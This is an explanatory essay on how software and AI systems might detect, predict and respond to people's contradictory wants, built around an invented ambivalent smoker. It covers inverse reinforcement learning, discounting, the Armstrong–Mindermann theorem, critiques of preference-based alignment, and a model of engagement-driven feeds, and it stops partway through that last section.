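# Machine recognition of contradiction and nuance in human behaviour

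## What contradictory and context-dependent behaviour is

People often want something and resist it, announce one plan and follow another, or behave one way at work and another among friends. Psychologists study such behaviour as ambivalence or as a gap between intention and action, and economists study it as inconsistent choice. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people with these conflicts get recommendations, reminders, advice and conversation from software. The software can fail to detect the conflict or to predict what the person will do, and it can treat the person well or badly whether or not it succeeds at either.

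Ruth, an invented smoker, has told her doctor, her sister and a quit-smoking app that she wants to stop. She buys no cigarettes from Monday to Thursday, but on Fridays she buys a packet on her way to meet friends, and she resents it when the app or her sister reminds her of her plan. Many smokers are in her position. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, that about half had tried within the past year, and that only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

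### The forms it takes

*Ambivalence* means holding favourable and unfavourable attitudes to the same thing at the same time. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) gives the example of pecan pie, which people like for its sweetness and dislike for its calories. Ruth feels this way about her Friday cigarette. Ambivalence differs from uncertainty, because she is quite sure that the cigarette is both pleasant and harmful to her. It also differs from indifference, though a common kind of questionnaire does not separate the two. On a single scale from "very bad" to "very good", Ruth will probably tick the middle to reflect both her views, and someone who has never thought about cigarettes will tick the middle too.

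Researchers avoid this problem by asking people to rate the good and the bad separately. One formula that Schneider and Schwarz give takes the average of the two ratings and subtracts the difference between them. If Ruth rates cigarettes 6 for good and 6 for bad, she scores 6. An indifferent person who gives two ratings of 1 scores 1, and an enthusiast who gives 6 for good and 1 for bad scores −1.5. When researchers used separate ratings on a set of photographs that psychologists had long treated as neutral, viewers reported liking and disliking them at once.

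A *preference reversal over time* is identified by comparing a person's preferences at two times. On Tuesday, Ruth would choose a smoke-free Friday, but when Friday comes she chooses to smoke. Ordinary changes of mood do not count. The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrated the distinction with a hotel guest who expects to want to watch the late film. A guest who has no objection to that desire makes sure the room has a television, while one who disapproves of it asks for a room without one.

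Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured how often people reverse an earlier choice. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something unhealthy like a chocolate bar or crisps, and let them choose again on the day. Among those who had first picked fruit, between 62% and 82% switched to the unhealthy snack, with the higher figure in the groups that were hungry on the day. Among those who had first picked the unhealthy snack, at most 8% switched to fruit.

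Their explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later, and a person counts later satisfaction at half its value. When the person chooses a snack to eat now, fruit comes to 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate to 100 + 50 = 150, so the person takes the chocolate. When the person chooses a week ahead, all the satisfaction is in the future and counts half, so the same values give 112.5 for fruit and 100 for chocolate, and the person orders fruit.

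The *intention–behaviour gap* is the shortfall between what people say they intend and what they do. One way to measure it is to find the share of people who intended to do something but did not do it. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier pooling of studies that put this share at 46% for exercise. Another way is to correlate intention with behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41, which means that differences in intention account for about a sixth of the differences in exercise. Both numbers describe groups, and Jekauc and colleagues warn against using them to predict what one person will do, since that person may act from habit when intention is low and fail to act when it is high.

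A person's stated intention can depend on how the question is asked. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking* disputes the usual estimate that some 70% of smokers want to quit, because researchers often get it from a single yes-or-no question or count people who tick the middle of a scale as wanting to quit. It proposes an index that combines the wish to quit, the person's own prediction of whether they will, any definite plan, and past attempts. Ruth would report a strong wish, a doubtful prediction, no plan and two failed attempts, so whether she "wants to quit" depends a good deal on which of these an interviewer asks about.

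*Context-dependent* behaviour changes with the setting and looks inconsistent only to an observer who ignores the setting. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) draws on observations of children at a six-week summer camp, an average of 167 hours for each child. For five situations, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult, the researchers recorded how each child behaved compared with what was normal in that situation, then checked whether the child's pattern recurred on a separate set of occasions. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning and less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach, and the two sets of observations correlated at 0.89. For a second child the correlation was 0.49. These cases are illustrative, but they show that an average over all situations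 would have discarded as error a pattern of the form "if this happens, then she does that". Ruth's pattern may be of this kind, and so may that of a 49-year-old man in *Rationalizations and identity conflict following smoking relapse*, who did not think of himself as a smoker although he often smoked with friends.

*Mixed signals* are words that disagree with tone, face or posture. For example, Ruth tells her sister "I'm definitely stopping" in a flat voice, looking at the floor. Clinicians often use such cues to judge whether a patient is wavering. González-González, Belharbi and colleagues collected examples for *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025) by having 300 people in Canada record answers to everyday prompts, including one about something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing. A mixed signal is only a clue to ambivalence,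 since Ruth's voice may be flat from tiredness.

### Four readings of one record

Ruth's statements and receipts together show *inconsistency*, which means choices, statements or actions of one person that no single stable ranking of options would produce. The record does not show the cause.

An observer might explain Ruth's Friday purchases as errors, such as a lapse of attention or a packet she bought for somebody else. Such errors should be random, but in the Amsterdam experiment nearly all the changes were from fruit to junk food. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) found a similar pattern in a grocery delivery scheme in Chicago and Los Angeles. When the food arrived, 46% of the 389 participants exchanged something they had ordered a week before, and their final baskets held less fruit and vegetables and more calories. Statistical tests ruled out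 chance. Ruth's purchases all fall on one day of the week, so they do not look random either.

She may instead have two real desires. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing never again, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. Such people, he argues, behave as if two selves took turns in command, though he declines to claim that the selves exist. In the rival account, a single self discounts the future. Schelling objects that a person who gives in knowing that remorse will follow within hours would need a discount rate of about 100% an hour. That objection is strong against a discount that compounds steadily with time, but it doesn't apply to the snack calculation, which marks down everything later than "now" just once. Both accounts therefore fit Ruth's receipts.

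Or she may have told her doctor the truth in January and changed her mind since. Intentions do change. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the variation in intentions to exercise was within the same people over time.

Finally, she may be responding to her circumstances (the friends, the bar and the end of the working week). If "a cigarette with friends on Friday" and "a cigarette alone on Tuesday" count as different options, one stable ranking of her preferences explains every purchase she makes. The only thing it doesn't explain is her statement that she wants to stop altogether.

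Observing more identical Fridays would do little to separate these readings, and several may be true together. Other evidence would help more. If circumstances drive the habit, she would probably not buy the packet in weeks when her friends are away. If she has changed her mind, she would probably stop telling people that she means to quit. If she has conflicting desires, she might gladly pay someone on a Tuesday to block Friday's purchase.

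### Detecting, predicting and responding

*Detecting* means noticing that a person is conflicted, *predicting* means forecasting what they will do, and *responding* means acting suitably towards them. All three can draw on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend. A system may have one of these three abilities without the others.

A shop can use last month's sales to predict very well that Ruth will buy her Friday packet, without detecting that she would rather not. Her sister hears the doubt in her voice but still can't tell what she will do at six o'clock. Detecting ambivalence can even be a reason to trust a forecast less. In *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity*, a study of Chinese adolescents, a favourable attitude to exercise predicted later intention about 27% less strongly when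 ambivalence was high than when it was low.

Detecting and predicting behaviour well does not guarantee a good response. Suppose the app correctly predicts that Ruth will waver at half past five on Fridays. Given that prediction, it could stay silent, send the reminder she resents, suggest ringing a friend, or sell a tobacco advertiser the chance to reach her then.

People also disagree about what a suitable response is. In his 1982 lecture, Schelling asks how we decide "which side we are on" when somebody asks for help now against their own later wishes. In familiar cases most people side with the earlier self who asked for help, but he finds it harder to take that side when someone is starving to be thin. Economists have usually treated the earlier, cooler choice as the true one, a habit that Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition". Letting the person decide only partly solves the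 problem. When the same researchers offered to lock in the grocery orders, 60% of the previously consistent participants accepted, but only 44% of those who had earlier changed their orders did, although they had the most to gain from the lock.

*Development of a Mobile Health Intervention with Personal Experiments for Smokers* reports that standard treatments may work for smokers like Ruth if the helper introduces them gently. Ambivalent smokers were willing to join trials that invited them to explore quitting without committing to it, and many went on to quit. Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for undecided people, is based on a similar idea. This evidence suggests that Ruth may resent the reminder itself, and that her resentment may not show whether she wants to stop.

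### Signal, noise and the human ceiling

No system can predict Ruth's answers perfectly, because her answers to the same question vary. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tests AI systems as stand-ins for survey respondents by looking at how far each person departs from the average answer to a question. The part of that departure that recurs when researchers ask the person again is *stable signal*, and the rest is *noise*. If Ruth reports a stronger wish to quit than most smokers do, both in spring and in summer, the lasting difference is signal and any fluctuation around it is noise. In the survey where Ahn and colleagues could separate the two, more than half of the variation was signal.

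Noise in this sense can be meaningful. If Ruth really changes her mind between two surveys, the change counts as noise. So does a difference that arises because she answered one survey on a Tuesday and the other on a Friday, even though someone who knew how Fridays affect her answers could have predicted it.

The *human ceiling* is the best score that can be expected, given how far people agree with each other or with their own earlier answers. The limit depends on how consistently Ruth answers when the task is prediction, and on how far the judges agree when it is detection. The three trained experts who labelled the Canadian videos agreed only in part about where hesitation occurred, so a program that matched one of them exactly would still have disagreed with the others. A low score may therefore reflect a hard question as well as a weak system. A high score can also mislead, because a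 program that predicted the average smoker's answer for every smoker would often come close to Ruth's answers without using any information about her.

### Language models and proxies

A *language model* is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it to do only this, using a vast body of writing, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Typically, people write sample replies and rate competing ones, and developers adjust the model to make replies like the favoured ones more likely. A base model given the start of Ruth's diary will tend to continue it the way such diaries usually go, including relapses, while an assistant has also learned which replies raters prefer. Those ratings are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want, which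 in this case is real help. Clicks and minutes of use are also proxies.

Researchers can also ask a model to answer as a given person would. A *persona* is the description of that person they give the model, which may be as short as "a woman of forty who smokes at weekends". A *digital twin* is a language model that uses detailed records of one real person to imitate that person's answers. An *optimisable unit* is a person represented only by a score or measure that a system tries to raise or lower. Ruth becomes one if the app records only how many smoke-free days she has had, or how often she has opened the app, and its only purpose is to increase that number.

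### Kinds of evidence

Research in this area uses several study designs, and a result from one seldom answers a question that calls for another. A model that passes a written test about a smoker who is unsure about quitting may still respond badly to a real one, and an inquiry into one company's product cannot show what all such products do.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators do | Question it can answer |
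|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | Derive consequences from stated assumptions about wants and choices | What could anyone infer from Ruth's purchases, even with unlimited records? |
| Written tests | Set short stories and questions with agreed answers | Can a model work out on paper what a character feels or intends? |
| Video datasets | Compare a program's labels with those of trained observers | Can a program spot hesitation where experts do? |
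| Choice experiments | Put the same options to people and models | Do a model's forecasts fit real choosers or ideally rational ones? |
| Simulations of particular people | Compare a digital twin's answers with the real person's | Do the answers fit Ruth, or only the average smoker? |
| Conversation studies | Observe or rate a system's exchanges with undecided people | Does it respond suitably, and does the person act differently afterwards? |
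| Observation of deployed products | Examine systems that already have users | What happens when developers train a product on engagement or approval? |
| Official inquiries | Gather documents and testimony under legal powers | What did a company know and do, and which rules applied? |

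## Theory: what can be inferred from inconsistent behaviour

To make Ruth's quit-smoking app help her get what she wants, its developers need a way to infer what she wants from what she does. Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a program searches for the behaviour with the highest total. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, who hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a goal to pursue. They expected a reward function to describe behaviour more briefly than a list of actions would. A reward function also covers situations that nobody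 has observed. For example, a number for how much Ruth values a day without smoking would still apply on a holiday unlike any she has taken, where a record of her habits would offer little guidance.

### Random error

The simplest version assumes that people always choose what is best for them, so a single slip would contradict it. Most researchers therefore use a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones:

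P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility)

Utility here means the total reward a person can expect from an action, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The model is called *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula in physics.

Suppose Ruth passes the shop on a Friday and can buy a packet or walk on, and walking on is worth one unit more to her. The chance that she buys is then 1/(1 + exp(β)). With β at 0, she takes no account of her own interests and buys half the time. She buys 27% of the time with β at 1, 12% with β at 2, and under 1% with β at 5. No value of β makes her buy more than half the time.

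If the app records a purchase on 40 Fridays out of 50, the model can reproduce that record only if buying has the higher utility, so it represents Ruth as a woman who prefers to smoke and slips up on the ten Fridays when she doesn't. More data makes the mistake worse. With β = 1 and even starting odds between two hypotheses, that she prefers buying by one unit or walking on by one unit, each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers buying" by about 2.7. After ten purchases in a row, the odds are roughly 22,000 to 1. Random error averages out over many Fridays because it scatters choices in both directions, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that pushes the same way every Friday.

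Forty purchases in 50 fix only the product of β and the difference in utility, at about 1.39, so Ruth may have a strong wish that she acts on erratically or a weaker one that she acts on reliably. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, describes this trade-off between the scale of the reward and the scale of the noise as a general one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity, which remains even when the noise model is correct. If Ruth gained some points for arriving at the bar and lost them when she left, with due allowance for discounting, her best course of action would stay the same, so her behaviour can never show whether she had those points. Such ambiguities are fairly harmless, because changing the scale does not alter which option she prefers, and observing her in enough different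 settings can narrow down much of the rest.

### Discounting and temptation

A natural improvement is to include the bias in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) do this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of their opening examples is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

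*Hyperbolic discounting* is a bias in which a person multiplies the value of anything d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k at 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the preference reverses. Discounting that compounds at a steady rate never produces such reversals, because each extra day reduces value by the same proportion, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that it is the only form of discounting that never does.

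The formula fits Ruth's week. Suppose Friday's cigarette is worth 10 to her when she smokes it, and the satisfaction of having gone without is worth 15 on Saturday. On Tuesday the cigarette is three days away and counts for 10/4 = 2.5, while Saturday's satisfaction counts for 15/5 = 3, so she plans not to smoke. On Thursday both count for 5. On Friday the cigarette counts for 10 and the satisfaction for 7.5, so she buys the packet.

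How a person who discounts the future behaves also depends on whether she foresees that her preferences will reverse. Evans and colleagues distinguish *naive* planners, who assume that their future selves will weigh things as they do now, from *sophisticated* planners, who predict their own reversals. In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and goes in for doughnuts instead. Beth foresees this temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there were no other route, Beth would walk past the doughnut shop if she valued the café enough and correctly predicted that she could resist. Otherwise, she would settle for a nearer doughnut shop from the start.

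To interpret such walks, the researchers wrote a program that considers many imaginary people, each with particular tastes and beliefs, a value of k, a level of random error, and a type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). The program calculates how likely each of them would be to take the observed route, then updates the probability that the walker matches that person. Alice's walk implies that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have kept going. When the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once, the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to random error.

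The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. A group of 120, who had already seen the walker choose the café twice, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Others, who knew nothing about the walker, more often proposed that she had not known a shop was open or closed, or that she liked one doughnut shop better. Of 50 people asked about the three walks, 54% thought she preferred the café. The researchers describe this as a majority that agrees with their program, but the margin of error was seven points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. The program was also compared with onlookers' judgments rather than with what anyone actually wanted, and Evans and colleagues list a better standard of comparison among the priorities for further work.

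Still, the approach can use evidence that the random-error model discards. If Ruth crosses the road every Friday to avoid the tobacconist, Boltzmann rationality treats the detour as a small mistake. A model that includes sophisticated planners can treat it as a sign that she is tempted and would rather not be.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The researchers chose hyperbolic discounting as the bias, but Ruth might have a different one. It would be better to learn from her behaviour both what she wants and how she is biased, without deciding in advance what either looks like. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this cannot be done from behaviour alone.

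They assume the app already knows Ruth's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her longer would add nothing. They then divide the policy into a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her good sense and her biases. A planner and a reward function fit Ruth if putting the reward function into the planner gives her policy.

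The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy in question, here Ruth's. So even a complete record of her behaviour rules out no hypothesis about what she wants, and every row of this table fits her equally well.

| What Ruth wants | How she turns wants into actions |
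|---|---|
| To stop smoking | Sensibly, except that she gives too much weight to the present |
| Exactly what she does, Friday packet included | She takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine |
| Anything except what she does | She takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward |
| The reverse of the top row: ill health is good, and Friday's pleasure is bad | She acts as the woman in the top row would if her wants were the opposite of what they are |

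Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result about machines with faulty reward signals to a helper serving a person whose wants are unknown in this way. They show that, whatever the helper does, there is some possible set of wants for which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, cannot rule out the rows of the table that most readers will find silly. Scientists usually rely on this principle to deal with the unlimited number of silly hypotheses that fit their data. The paper measures the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits Ruth also generates her policy, with one short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three middle rows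 come close to that minimum because they need only a program for her policy plus a line or so, such as "reward 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". The bottom row needs the program for the top row and a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the top row. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

The theorem about fit is certain, and nearly trivial. The results about simplicity assume a programming language in which basic operations are short, because otherwise someone could invent a language in which the true account of Ruth has the code "0". The claim that the sensible account is *more* complex than the silly ones is only a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is, for which goods and in which people, and that these judgements are partly arbitrary. Americans and Indians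 explain the same behaviour differently, for instance, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambling are rational. The conjecture may well be right, but even if it were false, simplicity would still give no grounds for choosing between a Ruth who wants to stop and a Ruth who wants the reverse.

Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't solve the app's problem either. Her policy includes what she says, and a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants fits her words as well as any other. Testing whether she would pay on a Tuesday to have Friday's purchase blocked has the same problem, though it would seem decisive to most people. Unless we already assume that people pay for things they want, her payment isn't evidence that she wants to stop.

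Ruth's sister assumes it, and so does nearly everyone else. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. They infer that people must share many of them, since people regularly agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. They also see the theorem as an instance of Hume's argument that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. Developers therefore have to build some assumptions about people into a system, though they can choose which ones.

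### Which assumptions, and what they buy

One candidate is that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours this idea, which psychologists call *resource rationality*. It treats habits and biases as short cuts taken by a mind that cannot calculate everything, and gives more weight to decisions that a person has thought about for longer. Nobody saves effort by reliably choosing the worst option, so the bottom rows of the table look implausible from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. If it does, it succeeds as a normative assumption of the kind that the theorem requires. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases were good solutions in the conditions in which humans evolved. They thought it extremely hard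 to apply, and objected that it equates human goals with evolution's.

Another assumption is that a person is still learning. On this assumption, Ruth is still finding out what works on her third attempt to quit, and her early failures may be weak evidence of what she wants. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assuming either that the learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that her choices settle over time into the Boltzmann pattern around the best option. They proved guarantees for some methods about how well an observer can recover the reward, and proved that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

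Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible and to learn the planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a program that attributes all behaviour to a preference for immediate reward might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

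They started by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The upside-down planner also fits this assumption, so they had to add to it, and they tried two ways. In one version, the program was first trained on tasks for which the person's goals were given. In the other, it began with a planner trained to behave almost optimally and then adjusted it. They tested both on simulated people finding their way around small grids. Some of these simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident or given to hyperbolic discounting, and half made random errors as well. They scored each method by how much reward the person would get from a helper that acted on its conclusions.

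Averaged over all the simulated people, a program that assumed perfect choice earned 67% of the maximum reward, and one that assumed Boltzmann choice earned 80%. A program that learned the planner earned 90% with the known tasks and 86% with the near-optimal start. When the researchers removed that start without replacing it, the score fell to about 3%. This drop illustrates the theorem, since the program had the same data and lacked only the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

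Shah and colleagues describe their results as mixed, because a neural network that learns to plan also plans imprecisely. With a simulated person who chose perfectly, exact calculation scored 98% and the learned planner 87%. They conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning it. For naive discounters who made no random errors, exact calculation that wrongly assumed perfect choice did beat the learned planner, 96% to 91%. But when the discounters also made random errors, the learned planner scored 98.5% and exact calculation 48%. The second comparison seems more relevant because real people are both biased and erratic, though no real people took part.

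Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make it easier to infer what a person wants. In one of their simulations, a driver merges into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she cares about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about that preference. One who plans only three steps ahead behaves differently if she cares a lot about speed, because she starts to overtake and runs off the road. Watching the three-step driver removed about half of a program's uncertainty about which of four sets of wants she had, while watching the seven-step driver removed less than 1%. In a separate set of small random problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

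Ruth's reversal is informative in the same way. Someone who never buys cigarettes shows only that she values going without more than smoking. Suppose the app asks Ruth each evening whether she still plans a smoke-free Friday, and she says yes on Wednesday and no on Thursday. If k is 1, going without must be worth between about 1.33 and 1.5 times as much to her as the cigarette. If she had given the same answer every evening, her answers would not have narrowed the ratio to this range.

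But the calculation needs k. If Ruth's true k is 4, the same two answers put the ratio between about 1.44 and 1.8. The simulated programs in Chan and colleagues' main comparison were likewise given the kind and strength of the bias in advance, so their result does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann. It shows how much the right assumption helps once somebody supplies it. When a program assumed Boltzmann rationality about people with a systematic bias, its conclusions could be worse than its guesses before it had seen any behaviour. In many cases, having the right kind of bias without its exact strength was enough to do better than that. This is fairly encouraging for Ruth's developers, since a rough model of temptation may serve her better than a precise model of random error.

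### Birhane's argument from indeterminacy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what Ruth will do. Birhane (2021), in *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, argues that no one could know this. Drawing on complexity science and on theories that treat thinking as something the whole body does in its surroundings, she describes people as ambiguous, indeterminable and inherently unpredictable. In her view, machine learning systems inherit the worldview of Descartes and Newton, and they impose order and stability on people when they sort them and predict their actions. Her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), adds that the patterns these systems find are often old social norms and stereotypes, and that prediction harms marginalized people most.

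Several claims are mixed together here, and evidence bears on each differently. The claim that people are unpredictable is partly a matter of measurement, and it is wrong as a blanket statement. A shop can forecast Ruth's Friday packet, and in the survey mentioned earlier, more than half of what set individuals apart from the average answer recurred when researchers asked again. A weaker claim, that no system will ever predict everything a particular person does, is surely true, but few people who build such systems would deny it. The claim that people are indeterminable *in principle* is philosophical. Forecasts cannot settle it, because a forecast that failed might have succeeded with better data, and the next forecast after a success might fail.

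Researchers can check whether programs predict from stereotypes by replacing the information about Ruth with the average for women of her age and seeing whether the forecasts get any worse. They can also test the claim about harm at the margins by comparing how often a system errs about different groups and how serious the consequences are.

A model can impose order on behaviour in two senses. The first is by assumption. The Boltzmann model assumes, before any data are collected, that Ruth has a single ranking of her options, and it treats everything else she does as error. The second is causal, because acting on a forecast can help make it true. If an insurer classes Ruth as a lifelong smoker and stops offering her help to quit, she is more likely to remain one. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing people whose institutions act on such forecasts with similar people whose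 institutions do not.

Birhane's objection to prediction also differs from the one raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If Birhane is right, the app will often fail to predict what Ruth does. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, if they are right, means that the app could predict everything she does and still not identify what she wants. Better forecasting would therefore address only Birhane's objection.

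### Beyond preferences

All the methods so far depend on Ruth already having a set of preferences that can be found. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption. They call the usual approach to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) *preferentist*. This approach assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that AI should satisfy those preferences.

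One of their objections is that preferences can have gaps. A person may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may find neither better without finding them equally good, because they differ in ways that no common scale captures. A reward function cannot represent this. If she wavers, the Boltzmann model implies that the options are worth exactly the same to her. The attitude scale has the same flaw, since ambivalent and indifferent people both tick the middle.

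A deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Ruth might judge the Friday cigarette by health, pleasure, friendship and her promise to her sister. Her judgement by each standard could stay the same all week while the weights change when she walks into the bar. On some evenings she may not manage to weigh the standards at all.

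This describes her better than a single number does, but it makes the inference problem harder, because even more combinations of three hidden stages than of a planner and a reward could explain her behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's values. They suggest that language models could help, because these models have learned from human writing how people use words like "healthy" and "loyal". This would bring in the writers' normative assumptions, and human writing may be a reasonable source for them.

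They do not want to abolish reward functions, and they think a single scale is acceptable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. The example is unfortunate, because people can have conflicting preferences even in a task that narrow: nearly half the participants in the grocery experiment of Sadoff and colleagues exchanged part of their order when it arrived.

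They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A good assistant, as they describe it, admits that it is uncertain about what a person wants, and does not pretend to know which option is better when she faces a hard choice. It respects her autonomy but also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. If Ruth has just told her app, at half past five on a Friday, to stop sending reminders, it would have trouble following all of this, because respecting her autonomy suggests silence but respecting her values may suggest one more message. The proposal replaces the question of what Ruth prefers with the question of what a good helper would do, which people can at least debate openly, but it does not settle the answer.

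Later papers have mostly accepted the criticism but disagree about the remedy. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) considers the patches that economists have tried, such as ignoring choices that people make under addiction. To apply that rule to Ruth, someone must decide that her Friday purchase comes from addiction and her Tuesday resolution does not. Her preference ranking doesn't contain that information, so the judgement must rely on some outside idea of what it is for a person to do well. Such patches also only remove choices, and ignoring the Friday purchase does not explain why Ruth wants to stop. The paper proposes "thick models of value" instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with the AI system, so the preferences it is trying to follow change as it interacts with them.

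*Position* (2026), whose full title calls for aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", disagrees most sharply. It also rejects preferentism, but for a different reason. It argues that even coherent preferences that a community regards as legitimate often do damage, and that a negotiation among people who hold harmful values may endorse those values. It would therefore put a non-negotiable minimum standard ahead of any agreement, and it accepts that this would overrule a great many things people actually want. For Ruth, this would mean that someone else had decided in advance whether she may want a cigarette with friends.

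## Theory: what optimisation does to a person with conflicting wants

An app like Ruth's infers what she wants and then acts on its conclusions, usually by searching for whatever raises a quantity that its developers can measure. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, studied what this search does to people whose wants conflict. The platform in their model tries only to make its users happy, but it can still go wrong because it observes how long people stay, not how much they benefit. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

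### Engagement and benefit

Suppose Ruth's app adds a feed of short videos. In the model, two processes decide whether she watches the next one. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the video she has just seen. *System 2* looks ahead and weighs up the whole visit, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. Four quantities describe how she responds to a feed:

- *Value* (v) is the average benefit that system 2 gets from a video while it is still interested.
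- The *outside option* (W) is what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere, for instance asleep.
- *Span* (q) is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still has a use for another.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the chance that a video grips system 1, so that she goes on to the next without deciding to.

A visit has two parts. In the first, Ruth still gets something from the videos. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, for the same reason that it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six, and each video leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to grip system 1. This second part lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one gives her nothing and costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

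engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second line can also be written as v/(1 − q) − W × engagement, which is her gain from the videos she wanted minus the value of the time she spent on the whole visit. If the platform raises engagement through moreishness alone, the first term stays the same and each extra video leaves her worse off by W. If it raises engagement through span, each extra video gives her a net v − W, so she gains as long as v is larger than W.

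The numbers in the next table are invented. A video that Ruth wants is worth 1.8 to her on either feed, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth 1 to her. On the feed of practical advice, q is 0.875 and p is 0.5. On the feed of celebrity quarrels, q is 0.5 and p is 0.875.

| | Practical advice | Celebrity quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos she wants | 8 | 2 |
| Videos she watches after she has had enough | 1 | 7 |
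| Engagement | 9 | 9 |
| What the videos give her | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| What the same time elsewhere would have given her | 9 | 9 |
| Net benefit | +5.4 | −5.4 |

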